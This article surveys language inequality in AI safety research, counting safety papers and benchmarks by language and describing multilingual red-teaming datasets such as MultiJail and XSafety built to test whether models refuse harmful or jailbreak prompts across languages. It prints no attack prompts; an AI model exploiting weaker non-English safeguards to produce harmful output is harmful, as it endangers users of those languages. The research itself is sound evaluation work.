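# Measuring language inequality in AI safety research and evaluation benchmarks

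## What is language inequality in AI safety, and what can be counted?

Language inequality in AI safety is the uneven distribution, across the world's languages, of the research, training and testing meant to keep AI models from producing harmful output. It mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single model can answer in dozens of languages, but English dominates both AI safety research papers and the datasets used to test models for safety. If a model's safeguards work less well in another language, people who use it in that language face more risk.

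Researchers use "AI safety" in several senses. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) distinguish three in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. Content safety is about how a system deals with hateful, sexual, extremist or self-harm material. Jailbreak safety is about whether a user can talk a model into output its developers trained it to refuse. Agentic safety is about whether someone can lead a model that operates software tools into fraud or into leaking private data. They audited 21 resources with material in Hausa, Swahili or French and found only one that tested agentic safety. Most of what researchers know about how AI safety differs between languages therefore concerns harmful text.

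### How models learn to refuse, and how researchers test them

A language model first learns from raw text, a stage called pretraining, after which it will continue almost any text, harmful or harmless. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure used for the first ChatGPT. People write examples of good answers for the model to imitate, and they rank several of the model's own answers to a prompt. A separate "reward model" learns to predict those rankings, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted scores. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests in this process and reward answers that decline them. Most of the data for this stage is in English, according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*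 (Mustafa and Wu, 2026). A model may therefore have learned Bengali from the web but been trained on few examples of refusals in Bengali.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, with a scoring rule, that measures how often a model produces or permits harmful output. A red-teaming dataset is a collection of prompts that people wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour so that developers can find and fix it. The same collection often serves both purposes. Many services also run a guard model, a separate classifier that flags harmful prompts or answers. Some benchmarks test only the guard model.

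The usual result of a test is an unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers in a harmful way. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 300 prompts in one language and to 9 of the same 300 in English, the rates are 10% and 3%, and the safety gap is 7 percentage points. A low rate is weak evidence by itself, because a model that refused every request would score zero. A careful test therefore also counts over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

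### What makes a language "low-resource"

Researchers usually call the neglected languages low-resource, meaning that little digital text or labelled data exists in them, however many people speak them. (Labelled data is material to which people have attached the answers a system should learn, such as whether a message is hateful.) Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers on such languages from 2017 to 2023 and found no shared definition of the term. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, but some authors cited poverty, a language's absence from schools and government, a shortage of linguists, or how little say a community has over the technology that outsiders build for it. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computers and human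 language, and found the label applied to 1,073 languages, ranging from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion.

The most widely cited classification of languages by available data comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They measured labelled data by counting datasets in the large catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, and unlabelled data by counting Wikipedia pages. They then used the two counts to sort about 2,500 languages into six resource classes.

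| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion |
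| 4 | Underdogs | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion |

These counts can differ widely between languages with fairly similar numbers of speakers. Joshi and colleagues reported roughly 29 million native speakers of Dutch and 18 million of Somali, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the catalogues, while Somali had 5,500 articles and 2 entries.

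The classes are coarse, and they date from 2020. Each dataset counts as one unit whatever its size. Joshi and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that the amounts of data needed for translation, speech and question answering can't be compared. Wikipedia is also a doubtful gauge of how much text a language has. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) makes this objection and proposes redrawing the classes from the amount of text on the wider web. To check the classes, we can use the work of Massoud and Ahmadi, who scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts available for each. In pairs of languages from different classes, the language in the higher class had the higher score 96.2% of the time, but scores within Class 0 alone ranged from 0 to 60. The ranking of the classes therefore holds up well,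 though two languages in the same class may differ widely in resources.

Safety studies more often use a simpler measure, a language's share of Common Crawl. This is a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. Lai and colleagues called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, low-resource between 0.01% and 0.1%, and extremely low-resource below that. Later work commonly merges the bottom two bands, so that any language under 0.1% counts as low-resource.

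The threshold is inexact because Common Crawl assigns languages with an automatic detector that recognises 160 of them, and its published percentages cover only the primary language of each page. Languages outside the 160 therefore have no share, and a page in two languages counts towards only one. Common Crawl describes its data as biased towards English, whose share was 45.9% in the table that Lai and colleagues used and 41.1% in March 2026, according to Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), whose *M-GATE* tests grammar and translation in 30 languages. They add that the archive probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

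Neither measure accounts for how many people speak a language. In Lai and colleagues' figures, Swedish, with 13 million speakers, made up 0.70% of the archive, while Hindi, with 602 million, made up 0.16%. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) uses the 0.1% rule and classifies Tamil (86.7 million speakers) as low-resource and Italian (66.8 million) as high-resource. Across the languages for which Massoud and Ahmadi had population figures, the rank correlation between speakers and resources was 0.456, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Part of the mismatch arises because speakers and data are filed under different language codes. Massoud and Ahmadi found about 250 million people under the code for Malay, which scored only 24 because researchers file most of the data from that group of closely related varieties under Indonesian.

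Bengali and Swahili appear in many of the safety studies, and the measures disagree about both.

| Measure | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | About 230 million native (Mustafa and Wu); 272 million with second-language speakers (Lai and colleagues) | 18 million (Joshi and colleagues); 71 million with second-language speakers (Lai and colleagues) |
| Resource class | 3 | 2 |
| Common Crawl share, Lai and colleagues | 0.0930%, low | 0.0077%, extremely low |
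| Safety datasets | At least two native-authored benchmarks | More than Hausa, fewer than French |

Bengali is classed as low-resource in the language list of MultiJail, a widely used red-teaming dataset, because it falls 0.007 percentage points below the 0.1% threshold. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reproduces that list but also applies the threshold to Common Crawl's figures for November 2024, which make Bengali medium-resource. The choice of crawl can therefore determine whether a published average for "low-resource languages" includes one of the world's largest languages.

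Swahili is well below the threshold in the table, but Onuoha and colleagues placed it in a middle tier, between Hausa and French, because developers can find a fair amount of Swahili safety data. They report that Swahili also came out in the middle on most of the defects they audited, and take this as some independent support for the tier. This support is not very independent, because they chose the tier by the supply of datasets and then audited datasets. Their reasoning does show that a language can be short of either web text or test data without being equally short of the other.

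Any such label can also become outdated. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) therefore recommends "low-resourced" over "low-resource", because "low-resourced" describes a condition that a language can move out of, as Arabic has, and is harder to mistake for a property of the language.

### Scarcity of data, of evaluation and of institutions

Mustafa and Wu propose splitting the label into three kinds of scarcity. Data scarcity is a lack of text for pretraining and later training, which the web share and the Wikipedia count both measure. Evaluation scarcity is a lack of benchmarks designed for the language. Institutional scarcity is a lack of research groups, people who can annotate data, and speakers who help design the tests.

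Bengali illustrates why these should be kept separate. It has little web text for its number of speakers, yet researchers have built at least two safety benchmarks from prompts originally written in Bengali rather than translated into it. Mustafa and Wu observe that the languages with the most native-authored tests, which are Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian, tend to be those that institutions have invested in. The languages of Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and the languages of much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent, and collecting more web text would not provide annotators for them.

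Evaluation also seems to cover fewer languages than data does, at least in language technology as a whole. Massoud and Ahmadi found at least one published grammar for 2,964 languages, but only 210 appeared in any of the nine general multilingual benchmarks they checked. Institutional scarcity is the hardest of these to quantify, and researchers mostly infer it from who builds and funds the tests.

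### The language of a paper and the language it studies

Almost any count of research papers by language could refer to the language of the text or the language under study, and the two often differ. A paper in English may deal entirely with Gondi, a language of central India, and a paper in Chinese may test a model only on English prompts. A count by language of publication shows who can read and write the research. Measuring which users' languages receive attention requires a count by language under study.

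It can be hard to tell which language a paper studies, because many authors never name it. The linguist Emily Bender has long urged authors to always state the language they worked on, even when it is English, and this advice is now called the Bender rule. Otherwise, readers may mistake a finding about English for a finding about language in general. Joshi and colleagues cite her for the related point that most systems described as "language-agnostic" are not.

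Massoud and Ahmadi come closest to measuring compliance. Of 80,314 papers in the ACL Anthology up to July 2026, 22,504, or 28%, named at least one language in the title or abstract. True compliance must be higher, since authors may name the language later in the paper and some papers concern no particular language. Anyone who counts papers by language has to decide how to classify the rest, and the result depends heavily on whether an unnamed language is counted as English. Mentions can also overstate the attention a language receives, since it may appear only in passing in a long list. Joshi and colleagues noticed that papers had begun to mention Somali more often, and traced this to work on transferring systems to languages for which they had no training examples.

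### Five quantities, and the gaps between them

Researchers can measure five quantities. Research attention is the number of papers that study a language. Coverage is whether the language appears in a paper, dataset or test. The other three are the quality of the test data, the measured safety of a model in that language, and exposure, which is how many people use a system in the language and how much they use it. These quantities form a rough chain in which research produces datasets, datasets make tests possible, tests yield an unsafe-response rate, and a high rate does damage only where people use the system. A gap at one end of the chain does not establish a gap at every other step.

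Attention and coverage can diverge because datasets differ so much in breadth. MuTox, a dataset for detecting toxic speech, covers 30 languages, so one project can add languages that no other safety paper has studied. But ten papers on hate speech in a single language may leave every chatbot untested in that language. Coverage of one kind of safety also doesn't guarantee coverage of another. Onuoha and colleagues found an agentic test whose Swahili part they considered serious work, but it dealt with fraud and leaks of personal information, so it provides no evidence about hate speech or self-harm in Swahili.

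Coverage also doesn't measure quality. Onuoha and colleagues recommend judging each language's part of a multilingual dataset separately. A dataset described as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain, for one of the smaller languages, only a few hundred machine-translated prompts checked by one person. Massoud and Ahmadi give a similar warning about their own index, which credits a language for appearing in a resource regardless of how much text there is or how good it is.

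Bad test data makes the measured rate unreliable, but does not show that a model is unsafe. The error can go either way, because a garbled translation may hide the harm in a request from the model or leave the model with nothing it could usefully answer. Where no test exists, there is no rate to report, but the model might still behave well because refusals learned in English carry over to other languages to some degree. Mustafa and Wu argue that benchmarks translated from English largely measure this carry-over, and so give only a partial view of safety in the settings where people use the models.

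The language with the largest safety gap can account for less harm than another language. Suppose a model receives 500,000 harmful requests a month in one language and answers 2% of them harmfully, while in a second language it receives 20,000 and answers 10% harmfully. It gives 10,000 harmful answers in the first language and 2,000 in the second. Which language deserves attention first depends on whether one cares more about equal protection or total harm.

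Exposure is also easy to misjudge, because the number of speakers is a poor substitute for the number of users. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but Burkert and colleagues put it in their lowest resource tier because the Philippine internet runs largely on English. Many of those speakers may well use chatbots in English, or mix the two languages in one message. An unsafe-response rate for Tagalog would then describe only part of their risk.

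## Which languages do AI safety papers study?

Most AI safety papers study only English. The best evidence comes from *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), for which Yong, Ermis and colleagues read nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and recorded which languages each one studied. Of the papers that concerned safety, just over 77% studied only English.

### How Yong and colleagues counted

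The papers came from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the society whose archive Massoud and Ahmadi searched. Yong and colleagues selected papers whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", read them, and discarded the 28% that had nothing to do with the safety of language models. For each remaining paper, they recorded the topic, the languages covered, and whether the text named those languages. If a paper named none, they looked up the datasets it used for training and testing. The annotation file they released has 310 rows, and their yearly counts add up to 218 safety papers, which roughly fits the 28% discard rate.

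The annotators checked their consistency in four comparisons, with two of them labelling the same 20 papers each time. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.83 for the topic, 0.81 for whether a paper covered any language besides English, and 0.80 for whether it named its languages. The overlap between the two annotators' lists of languages averaged 0.96.

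These scores are high partly because most papers cover only English, and the overlap measure counts two annotators who both write "English" as agreeing perfectly. Only four or five papers in a set of 20 would cover another language, and kappa for whether a paper did so varied noticeably between the comparisons (a standard deviation of 0.15). A few papers may therefore be in the wrong group, which would hardly change the result for 2024 but could greatly change the results for the early years.

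### What "widening" means

The table gives the yearly counts from Yong and colleagues. "All others" combines papers on one non-English language with papers on two or more languages, which may include English. The last three columns are calculated from the counts.

| Year | English only | All others | Difference | Ratio | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6.0 | 85.7% |
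| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2.7 | 72.7% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 84.6% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 3.3 | 76.5% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 3.4 | 77.1% |
| Total | 169 | 49 | 120 | 3.4 | 77.5% |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the language gap is widening. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 at the start of the period and by 83 at the end. But the ratio of English-only papers to all others fell from 6.0 to 3.4, with large swings in between.

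The two results are compatible because the field grew from 7 papers in 2020 to 153 in 2024, and when a field grows in the same proportions, the absolute difference grows too. If the 2024 papers had divided six to one, as in 2020, about 131 would have been English-only and 22 would not, a difference of 109. The actual difference was 83.

Yong and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that the increase was "disproportionately concentrated in English-only research". Annual output rose by 146 papers between 2020 and 2024, and English-only papers accounted for 112 of these (77%). This share is below the English-only share in 2020 and almost the same as the one in 2023.

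The most cautious reading is that English-only papers stayed at roughly three quarters of the total while the total grew quickly. Between 2023 and 2024, the two years with the most papers, English-only work grew 4.5-fold and all other work grew 4.4-fold. The gap in the number of papers therefore widened, but this doesn't mean that researchers turned further towards English. Nor does the higher ratio of English-only to other papers in 2020 show that safety research has since become more balanced, because it depends on seven papers. If one of the six English-only papers had included a second language, the ratio would have been 2.5 instead of 6.0.

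The ratio describes how researchers divide their effort, while the difference describes how much faster published work on English accumulates. The number of papers that cover Swahili is more useful than either figure to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe in Swahili.

### Is safety research more English-centred than its field?

Safety papers are apparently about as likely to study only English as language technology papers in general, at least at ACL conferences. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, classified 7,906 language technology papers from 2023 to 2025 by the language they study. Of these, 6,152 (78%) studied only English, almost exactly the share among safety papers.

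The comparison is rough because the periods differ and because Barkhordar and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers. They instructed it to assume English when an abstract named no language but used a well-known English test. In a check of 100 papers, the model's labels exactly matched human labels for 93. If the comparison holds, safety researchers have largely inherited the imbalance from the discipline they work in.

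Other specialities rely on English much less. *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain* reports that English is the most common language of the legal texts studied, but at only 54%, and that work on Chinese texts has grown substantially. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching, could identify the language of only 195 of its 421 studies. English appeared in 89 of those (46%) and Chinese in 43 (22%). These shares are uncertain because they leave out more than half of the studies.

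Both reviews looked for papers in English, and *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain* (2023) names this as a source of bias. An English-language search alone therefore doesn't produce a share of 77%. The subject probably matters too, because a court ruling or a student's comment comes from a particular place, and anyone who studies it has to deal with the local language. A safety researcher can use English prompts to test a model that people use worldwide, and may never notice that this is a choice.

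### Other languages, alone and in groups

English appeared in nearly ten times as many safety papers as Chinese, the second most studied language. Yong and colleagues found that languages other than English are mostly studied "in herds", meaning in papers that cover many languages at once. This was true even of Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, and more so of Swahili and Telugu. Afrikaans appeared in a single paper, alongside about 30 other languages.

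A paper that broad has little room for what is particular to each language. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has supposedly taken on Western values. A test that only translates a list of English insults would miss this usage. They praise two narrower papers, one on disinformation in Bulgarian and one on offensive language in Nepali social media.

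However, this pattern is easy to overstate because it describes languages rather than papers. Yong and colleagues report that 19.2% of the multilingual papers appeared in workshops. The "all others" group has fewer than 50 papers, so only 5 out of 26 multilingual papers gives that percentage. The remaining papers, about 24 or roughly half of the group, each study a single language other than English. The typical language still appears mainly in long lists because one paper on 30 languages adds 30 appearances, while a paper on Nepali alone adds one.

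By this count, about 11% of the safety papers studied a single language other than English, compared with 4% (350 of 7,906) of the wider set classified by Barkhordar and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the workshops, which only Yong and colleagues included, but such studies don't seem to be rarer in safety research than in the rest of the field.

Workshops are smaller meetings, usually attached to a conference, and tend to be easier to get into. Yong and colleagues found that 25% of the safety papers on a single language other than English appeared in workshops, compared with 17% of English-only papers. They suggest that this work may face a higher barrier at the main conferences, or that workshops are better at fostering new areas of research. The evidence is weak because there were only 24 such papers. Six appeared in workshops, about two more than at the English-only rate.

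There is better evidence that reviewers treat such papers differently. Barkhordar and colleagues used a language model to search 15,645 peer reviews for comments in which reviewers judged a paper by its choice of language instead of its merits. The model flagged 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, 4.2% of reviews of papers that named several languages, and 0.4% of reviews of English-only papers. Most of the flagged comments were hostile, though in some the reviewer praised a paper just for choosing a neglected language. Reviewers most often complained that the authors hadn't shown their method worked in other languages, even when the authors had never claimed it would.

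Complaints like this give authors a reason to add languages, which would help to explain the herds. Reviewers made hostile comments of this kind most often about papers that present datasets and benchmarks, in 2.2% of reviews compared with 0.7% for papers on new modelling methods. Papers that present a safety benchmark for one language belong to the group that receives more of these comments.

Barkhordar and colleagues couldn't test whether biased reviews lead to rejections, because public reviews come mostly from accepted papers. They also studied language technology in general and didn't separate out safety papers. In a footnote, Yong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may be biased, in their case towards multilingual papers, and note that their count leaves out rejected work.

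### Differences between safety topics

Yong and colleagues sorted the safety papers into six topics: jailbreaks, toxicity and bias, factual errors, privacy, policy, and general alignment, which covers training models to behave as intended. English-only papers outnumbered multilingual ones in all six, with the largest gaps in alignment and jailbreaks. These two topics are also the closest to the refusal tests that researchers use to compare a model's safety across languages.

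Toxicity and bias showed a similar imbalance, even though what people find offensive varies widely between cultures. Privacy and policy had almost no multilingual papers. Privacy law differs from country to country, and Yong and colleagues worry that researchers are working out these problems almost entirely within an English-language framework. Some of these categories contain few papers, though, so a few new ones could change the results for policy or privacy within a year.

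### Papers that never mention English

About 86 of the English-only safety papers (50.6%) never used the word "English", which broke the Bender rule of naming the language studied. Every paper on another language, or on several, named its languages.

Leaving out papers that don't name the languages they study can have a large effect on a count by language. If Yong and colleagues had done this, they would have counted about 83 English-only papers and 49 others, an English-only share of 63%. The share they reported is different because they traced the datasets behind each paper.

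The habit of not naming English as the language studied is older than chatbot safety research. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) describes a search of paper titles in the ACL archive for the names of 122 languages. English was only the second most common name, although far more work dealt with English than with any other language. The paper's explanation is that many authors don't mention the language when it is English.

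Yong and colleagues propose that ACL venues publish the languages that authors report studying. The submission system already lets authors state these languages, but the organisers keep the information private. Publishing it would let others track the language balance every year without reading hundreds of papers.

### What the keywords miss

A search for "safe" and "safety" in abstracts is narrow. Yong and colleagues removed the irrelevant papers it returned, but they report no estimate of how many relevant papers it missed.

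Many researchers work on safety problems without using the word "safety". *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this work as ethics, and several of the papers appeared at ACL conferences. A keyword search could easily miss such papers. A count by language would also list them under English, without showing that they study a variety of English that safety systems handle badly.

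It is hard to tell whether the omissions raise or lower the measured English-only share. Work on hate speech and disinformation exists in many languages, and the abstracts may not contain the word "safety". If the filter lost many of these papers, the true English-only share is below 77%. But abstracts of English papers on jailbreaks may also leave out the word and use only terms like "attacks" and "harmful outputs". Losing those papers would make the measured share too low. A reliable answer would require reading a random sample of the abstracts that contain neither keyword.

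Researchers have run broader searches, but to answer other questions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve venues for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the matches. They sorted the remaining 6,442 papers into safety, ethics or a mixture, but did not sort them by language.

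Silva had a language model classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, rather than using keywords. The study defined safety narrowly, to cover misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Under this definition, most work on social bias counted as ethics. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's initial screening put only 27% in that class and most of the others under reliability or general machine learning.

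Researchers agree so little on what a safety paper is that no single percentage can describe the language balance of AI safety research. The 77% applies to papers at ACL venues that use the word "safe" or "safety". A count under Silva's definition would leave out much of the work on toxicity and bias, and the language balance could be quite different.

### What the choice of venues misses

Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they believed these publish more linguistically diverse work than the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. If they are right, more than 77% of safety research as a whole studies only English. They give no figures for the other conferences, but the assumption is reasonable because ACL conferences focus on language, while machine-learning researchers often use text only as an example of data.

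Silva found that most safety papers appear at four machine-learning conferences, the three above and AAAI. For 2024, Silva counted 580 safety papers in the main programmes of ten conferences, while Yong and colleagues counted 153 at ACL venues, including workshops. Their definitions differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Yong and colleagues' count clearly leaves out much of the field.

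Work published in other languages could shift the balance the other way. A study of a Chinese chatbot in a Chinese-language journal would not appear in an ACL search. The 77% figure is therefore probably an underestimate for English-language conferences in general, but it can't be used as a lower bound for research worldwide.

No comparable count seems to exist for NeurIPS, ICLR or the preprint server arXiv. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because preprints haven't passed peer review and many later appear as conference papers, which would be counted twice. There also seems to be no count for the online forums where alignment researchers post informal work, or for Chinese-language publications, although a count published in Chinese could easily go unnoticed in the English-language literature.

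No one appears to have repeated the survey by Yong and colleagues, which ends in 2024, on papers from 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap because the field has grown so quickly. Silva found 34 safety papers from 2020, 580 from 2024 and 1,282 from 2025. The 2025 papers make up 59% of all the safety papers Silva found from 2020 to 2025.

Someone could update the count by running the safety papers that Silva identified through the language classifier that Barkhordar and colleagues used. The main difficulty would be the papers that don't name their language. Barkhordar and colleagues report that most of the classifier's errors occurred on papers that study English without naming it or on multilingual papers with an unclear list of languages. Half of the English-only safety papers never name English, so people would still need to check the datasets behind a sample of them.

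### A review of low-resource languages

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) reviews only research that goes beyond English. It covers training methods, risks, benchmarks and the transfer of safety behaviour between languages. The researchers searched three large databases and found about 1,500 records, of which 1,300 remained after they removed duplicates. An automatic filter based on dates and keywords cut these to 242. The researchers then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 70 papers, and chose 50 of those.

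Lemofouet and colleagues checked the papers that the screening model had rejected and found none that they needed, which makes its use less worrying. They also dropped 20 of the 70 papers it had kept, so people made the final choice. The keyword filter had a much larger effect, because it removed more than 1,000 records before the model screened any.

The review included only papers written in English and excluded those that studied safety only in English. The second rule removed most research on English, so the review can't measure how much safety research concerns English. English was still the most common language in the 50 remaining papers. A likely reason is that researchers who test another language usually include English for comparison.

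The review includes only papers written in English, so it shares the bias it studies. It would exclude a study of Hausa published in French, or of Quechua published in Spanish, however relevant. Lemofouet and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed locally published research, but how much is unknown. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* points out that English search terms limit how many studies of other languages can enter a review, but don't by themselves determine the share of English among the included studies. The same caution applies to Yong and colleagues, who also searched with English words.

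The search terms also favoured four African languages, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, because they included no others by name. General terms such as "multilingual" and "low-resource" brought in some research on other languages, including Kazakh and Tibetan. But a paper on a single Asian or American language was less likely to be found if it didn't use such terms. The review is therefore a weak basis for ranking regions by how much research they receive.

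The review's finding that African languages have few safety benchmarks is more convincing, because the search favoured those languages and still found few. The main doubt is that the review excluded work written in French, Portuguese or Arabic, which are languages of research in much of Africa.

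## Which languages do safety benchmarks and red-teaming datasets cover?

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models and found that 113 of them (78.5%) were entirely in English. The share is about the same among research papers.

### Datasets that contain only English

Röttger and colleagues asked other researchers to suggest datasets because keyword searches miss many relevant ones. In January 2024 they put a list of 44 datasets on a website and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, which brought in 51 more. They found another 49 by following the references in the papers behind these 95. The review covers June 2018 to December 2024 and defines safety broadly to include social bias, toxicity, harmful instructions, moral values, and behaviour such as flattering users or seeking power.

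Of the 31 datasets that included a language other than English, ten were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The other 16 combined English with at least one more language. English therefore appeared in 129 of the 144 datasets, or 90%.

Most of the languages come from one dataset, MultiTP, in which models choose whose lives to spare in moral dilemmas. It covers 106 languages through machine translation from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

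The English-only share may be slightly too high because Röttger and colleagues included only datasets that anyone can download from GitHub or Hugging Face, and they asked for suggestions on two mainly English-language platforms. A Korean dataset available only on request, for example, would not count. Still, Yong and colleagues found almost the same share for papers (77.5%) using a different method, which makes the rough figure more credible.

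### Datasets that go beyond English

In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed safety studies that used at least one language other than English. They searched Google Scholar in May 2025, screened the first ten pages of results, and added papers from the review by Röttger and colleagues and from an AI search tool. They then read 68 papers in full and kept 43.

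These papers' datasets cover 111 languages. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, followed by Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, German, Korean and Portuguese. The number of speakers explains little of this order. Hindi has roughly nine times as many speakers as Italian but ranks below it, and Bengali is not in the top ten. Italian probably ranks high because European teams test it together with French, German and Spanish.

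The total of 111 languages also depends heavily on the broadest dataset in the review, which covers 107 and is almost certainly MultiTP. Many languages may therefore be on the list only because someone machine-translated a set of moral dilemmas into them.

Indo-European languages appear in 84.6% of the datasets, Sino-Tibetan languages in 53.8%, and Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa, in 41.0%. Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, appear in about a fifth. Turkic and Dravidian languages each appear in fewer than 11%, although the Dravidian family includes Tamil and Telugu, which are widely spoken.

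Krasnodębska and colleagues also sorted the languages into the six resource classes and reported, for each class, the share of datasets that include at least one of its languages. Their percentages all correspond to whole numbers of datasets if the total is 39, so the third column below uses that total.

| Resource class | Datasets with at least one language | Number of datasets, out of 39 | Languages in the class |
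|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.7% | 35 | 7 |
| 4 | 69.2% | 27 | 18 |
| 3 | 48.7% | 19 | 28 |
| 2 | 28.2% | 11 | 19 |
| 1 | 20.5% | 8 | 222 |
| 0 | 7.7% | 3 | 2,191 |

The counts are slightly inconsistent. Chinese alone is in 22 datasets, but the percentage for the whole Sino-Tibetan family implies 21. Small differences between languages or families therefore mean little.

Krasnodębska and colleagues write that they omitted papers on only one language because these resembled the others in construction and findings. Yet ten of the datasets they counted have just one language, including several in Chinese and one in French. The review therefore includes some single-language datasets but leaves out an unknown number of others. These omissions probably lower the count for Chinese most, since Röttger and colleagues had found ten datasets in Chinese alone.

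Krasnodębska and colleagues also merged variants of a language, such as Brazilian and European Portuguese, because many papers don't specify which one they used. This makes the counts easier to compare, but it also means a dataset written for Brazil counts as coverage for Portugal. Slang, slurs and laws can differ between the two countries even where the grammar is nearly the same.

### Why "at least one language" flatters coverage

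A dataset counts towards a resource class if it includes at least one language from that class, however few prompts it has in that language. Suppose ten datasets each have 1,000 prompts in each of four class 5 languages, and three of them also have 100 prompts each in the same class 0 language. By this rule, 30% of the datasets cover class 0. But only 300 of the 40,300 prompts (0.7%) are in a class 0 language, and the datasets cover only one of the class's 2,191 languages (0.05%).

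The rule also favors large classes, because a dataset can qualify for class 0 with any of 2,191 languages but for class 5 with only seven. The real gap between the classes is therefore probably much wider than 89.7% versus 7.7%. Counting the prompts in each language, or the languages in each class that have at least, say, 300 prompts, would measure it better.

### What the main multilingual datasets contain

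Much of the evidence on safety differences between languages comes from a few datasets, several of which are translations. To build MultiJail, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, 2023) collected 315 harmful English prompts and had native speakers translate them into nine other languages, three from each Common Crawl band: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese; Arabic, Korean and Thai; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

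XSafety, from *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), is unusual because most of its prompts come from a Chinese benchmark. Wang and colleagues machine-translated 2,800 prompts and paid professional translators to correct them in two rounds. M-ALERT, from *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024), is much larger. Friedrich and colleagues translated about 15,000 English prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish with several translation systems and kept the output that scored best on an automatic measure of quality. PolyGuardPrompts, which accompanies the guard model in *PolyGuard* (2025), also relies on machine translation. Existing safety classifiers sorted its prompts into categories.

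For the Aya Red-teaming dataset, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as "global", meaning that people anywhere would recognise it, or "local" to a culture. According to *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), RTP-LX combines prompts that professionals translated from English with prompts that people wrote to bring out toxic language particular to one culture.

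LinguaSafe (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines material that people originally posted in each language, translated English datasets, and translations adapted to local culture. BabelSafe, which first appeared as ML-Bench in *ML-BENCH&GUARD* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses prompts written by language models instead of translations or prompts written by native speakers. The models extracted safety rules from 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines on AI, then wrote prompts about those rules in the language of each source.

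| Dataset | Languages | Size | Source of the prompts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | 3,150 | English, translated by native speakers | Refusal of requests about crime, abuse, self-harm, weapons and other harms |
| XSafety | 10 | 28,000 | Mostly Chinese, machine-translated and then corrected | 14 issues, from insults and crime to attempts to override instructions |
| Aya Red-teaming | 8 | 7,419 | Native-authored | Global and local harms, including discrimination, violence and self-harm |
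| RTP-LX | 28 | 38,000 | Translated from English, some written for one culture | Toxic continuations of a given text |
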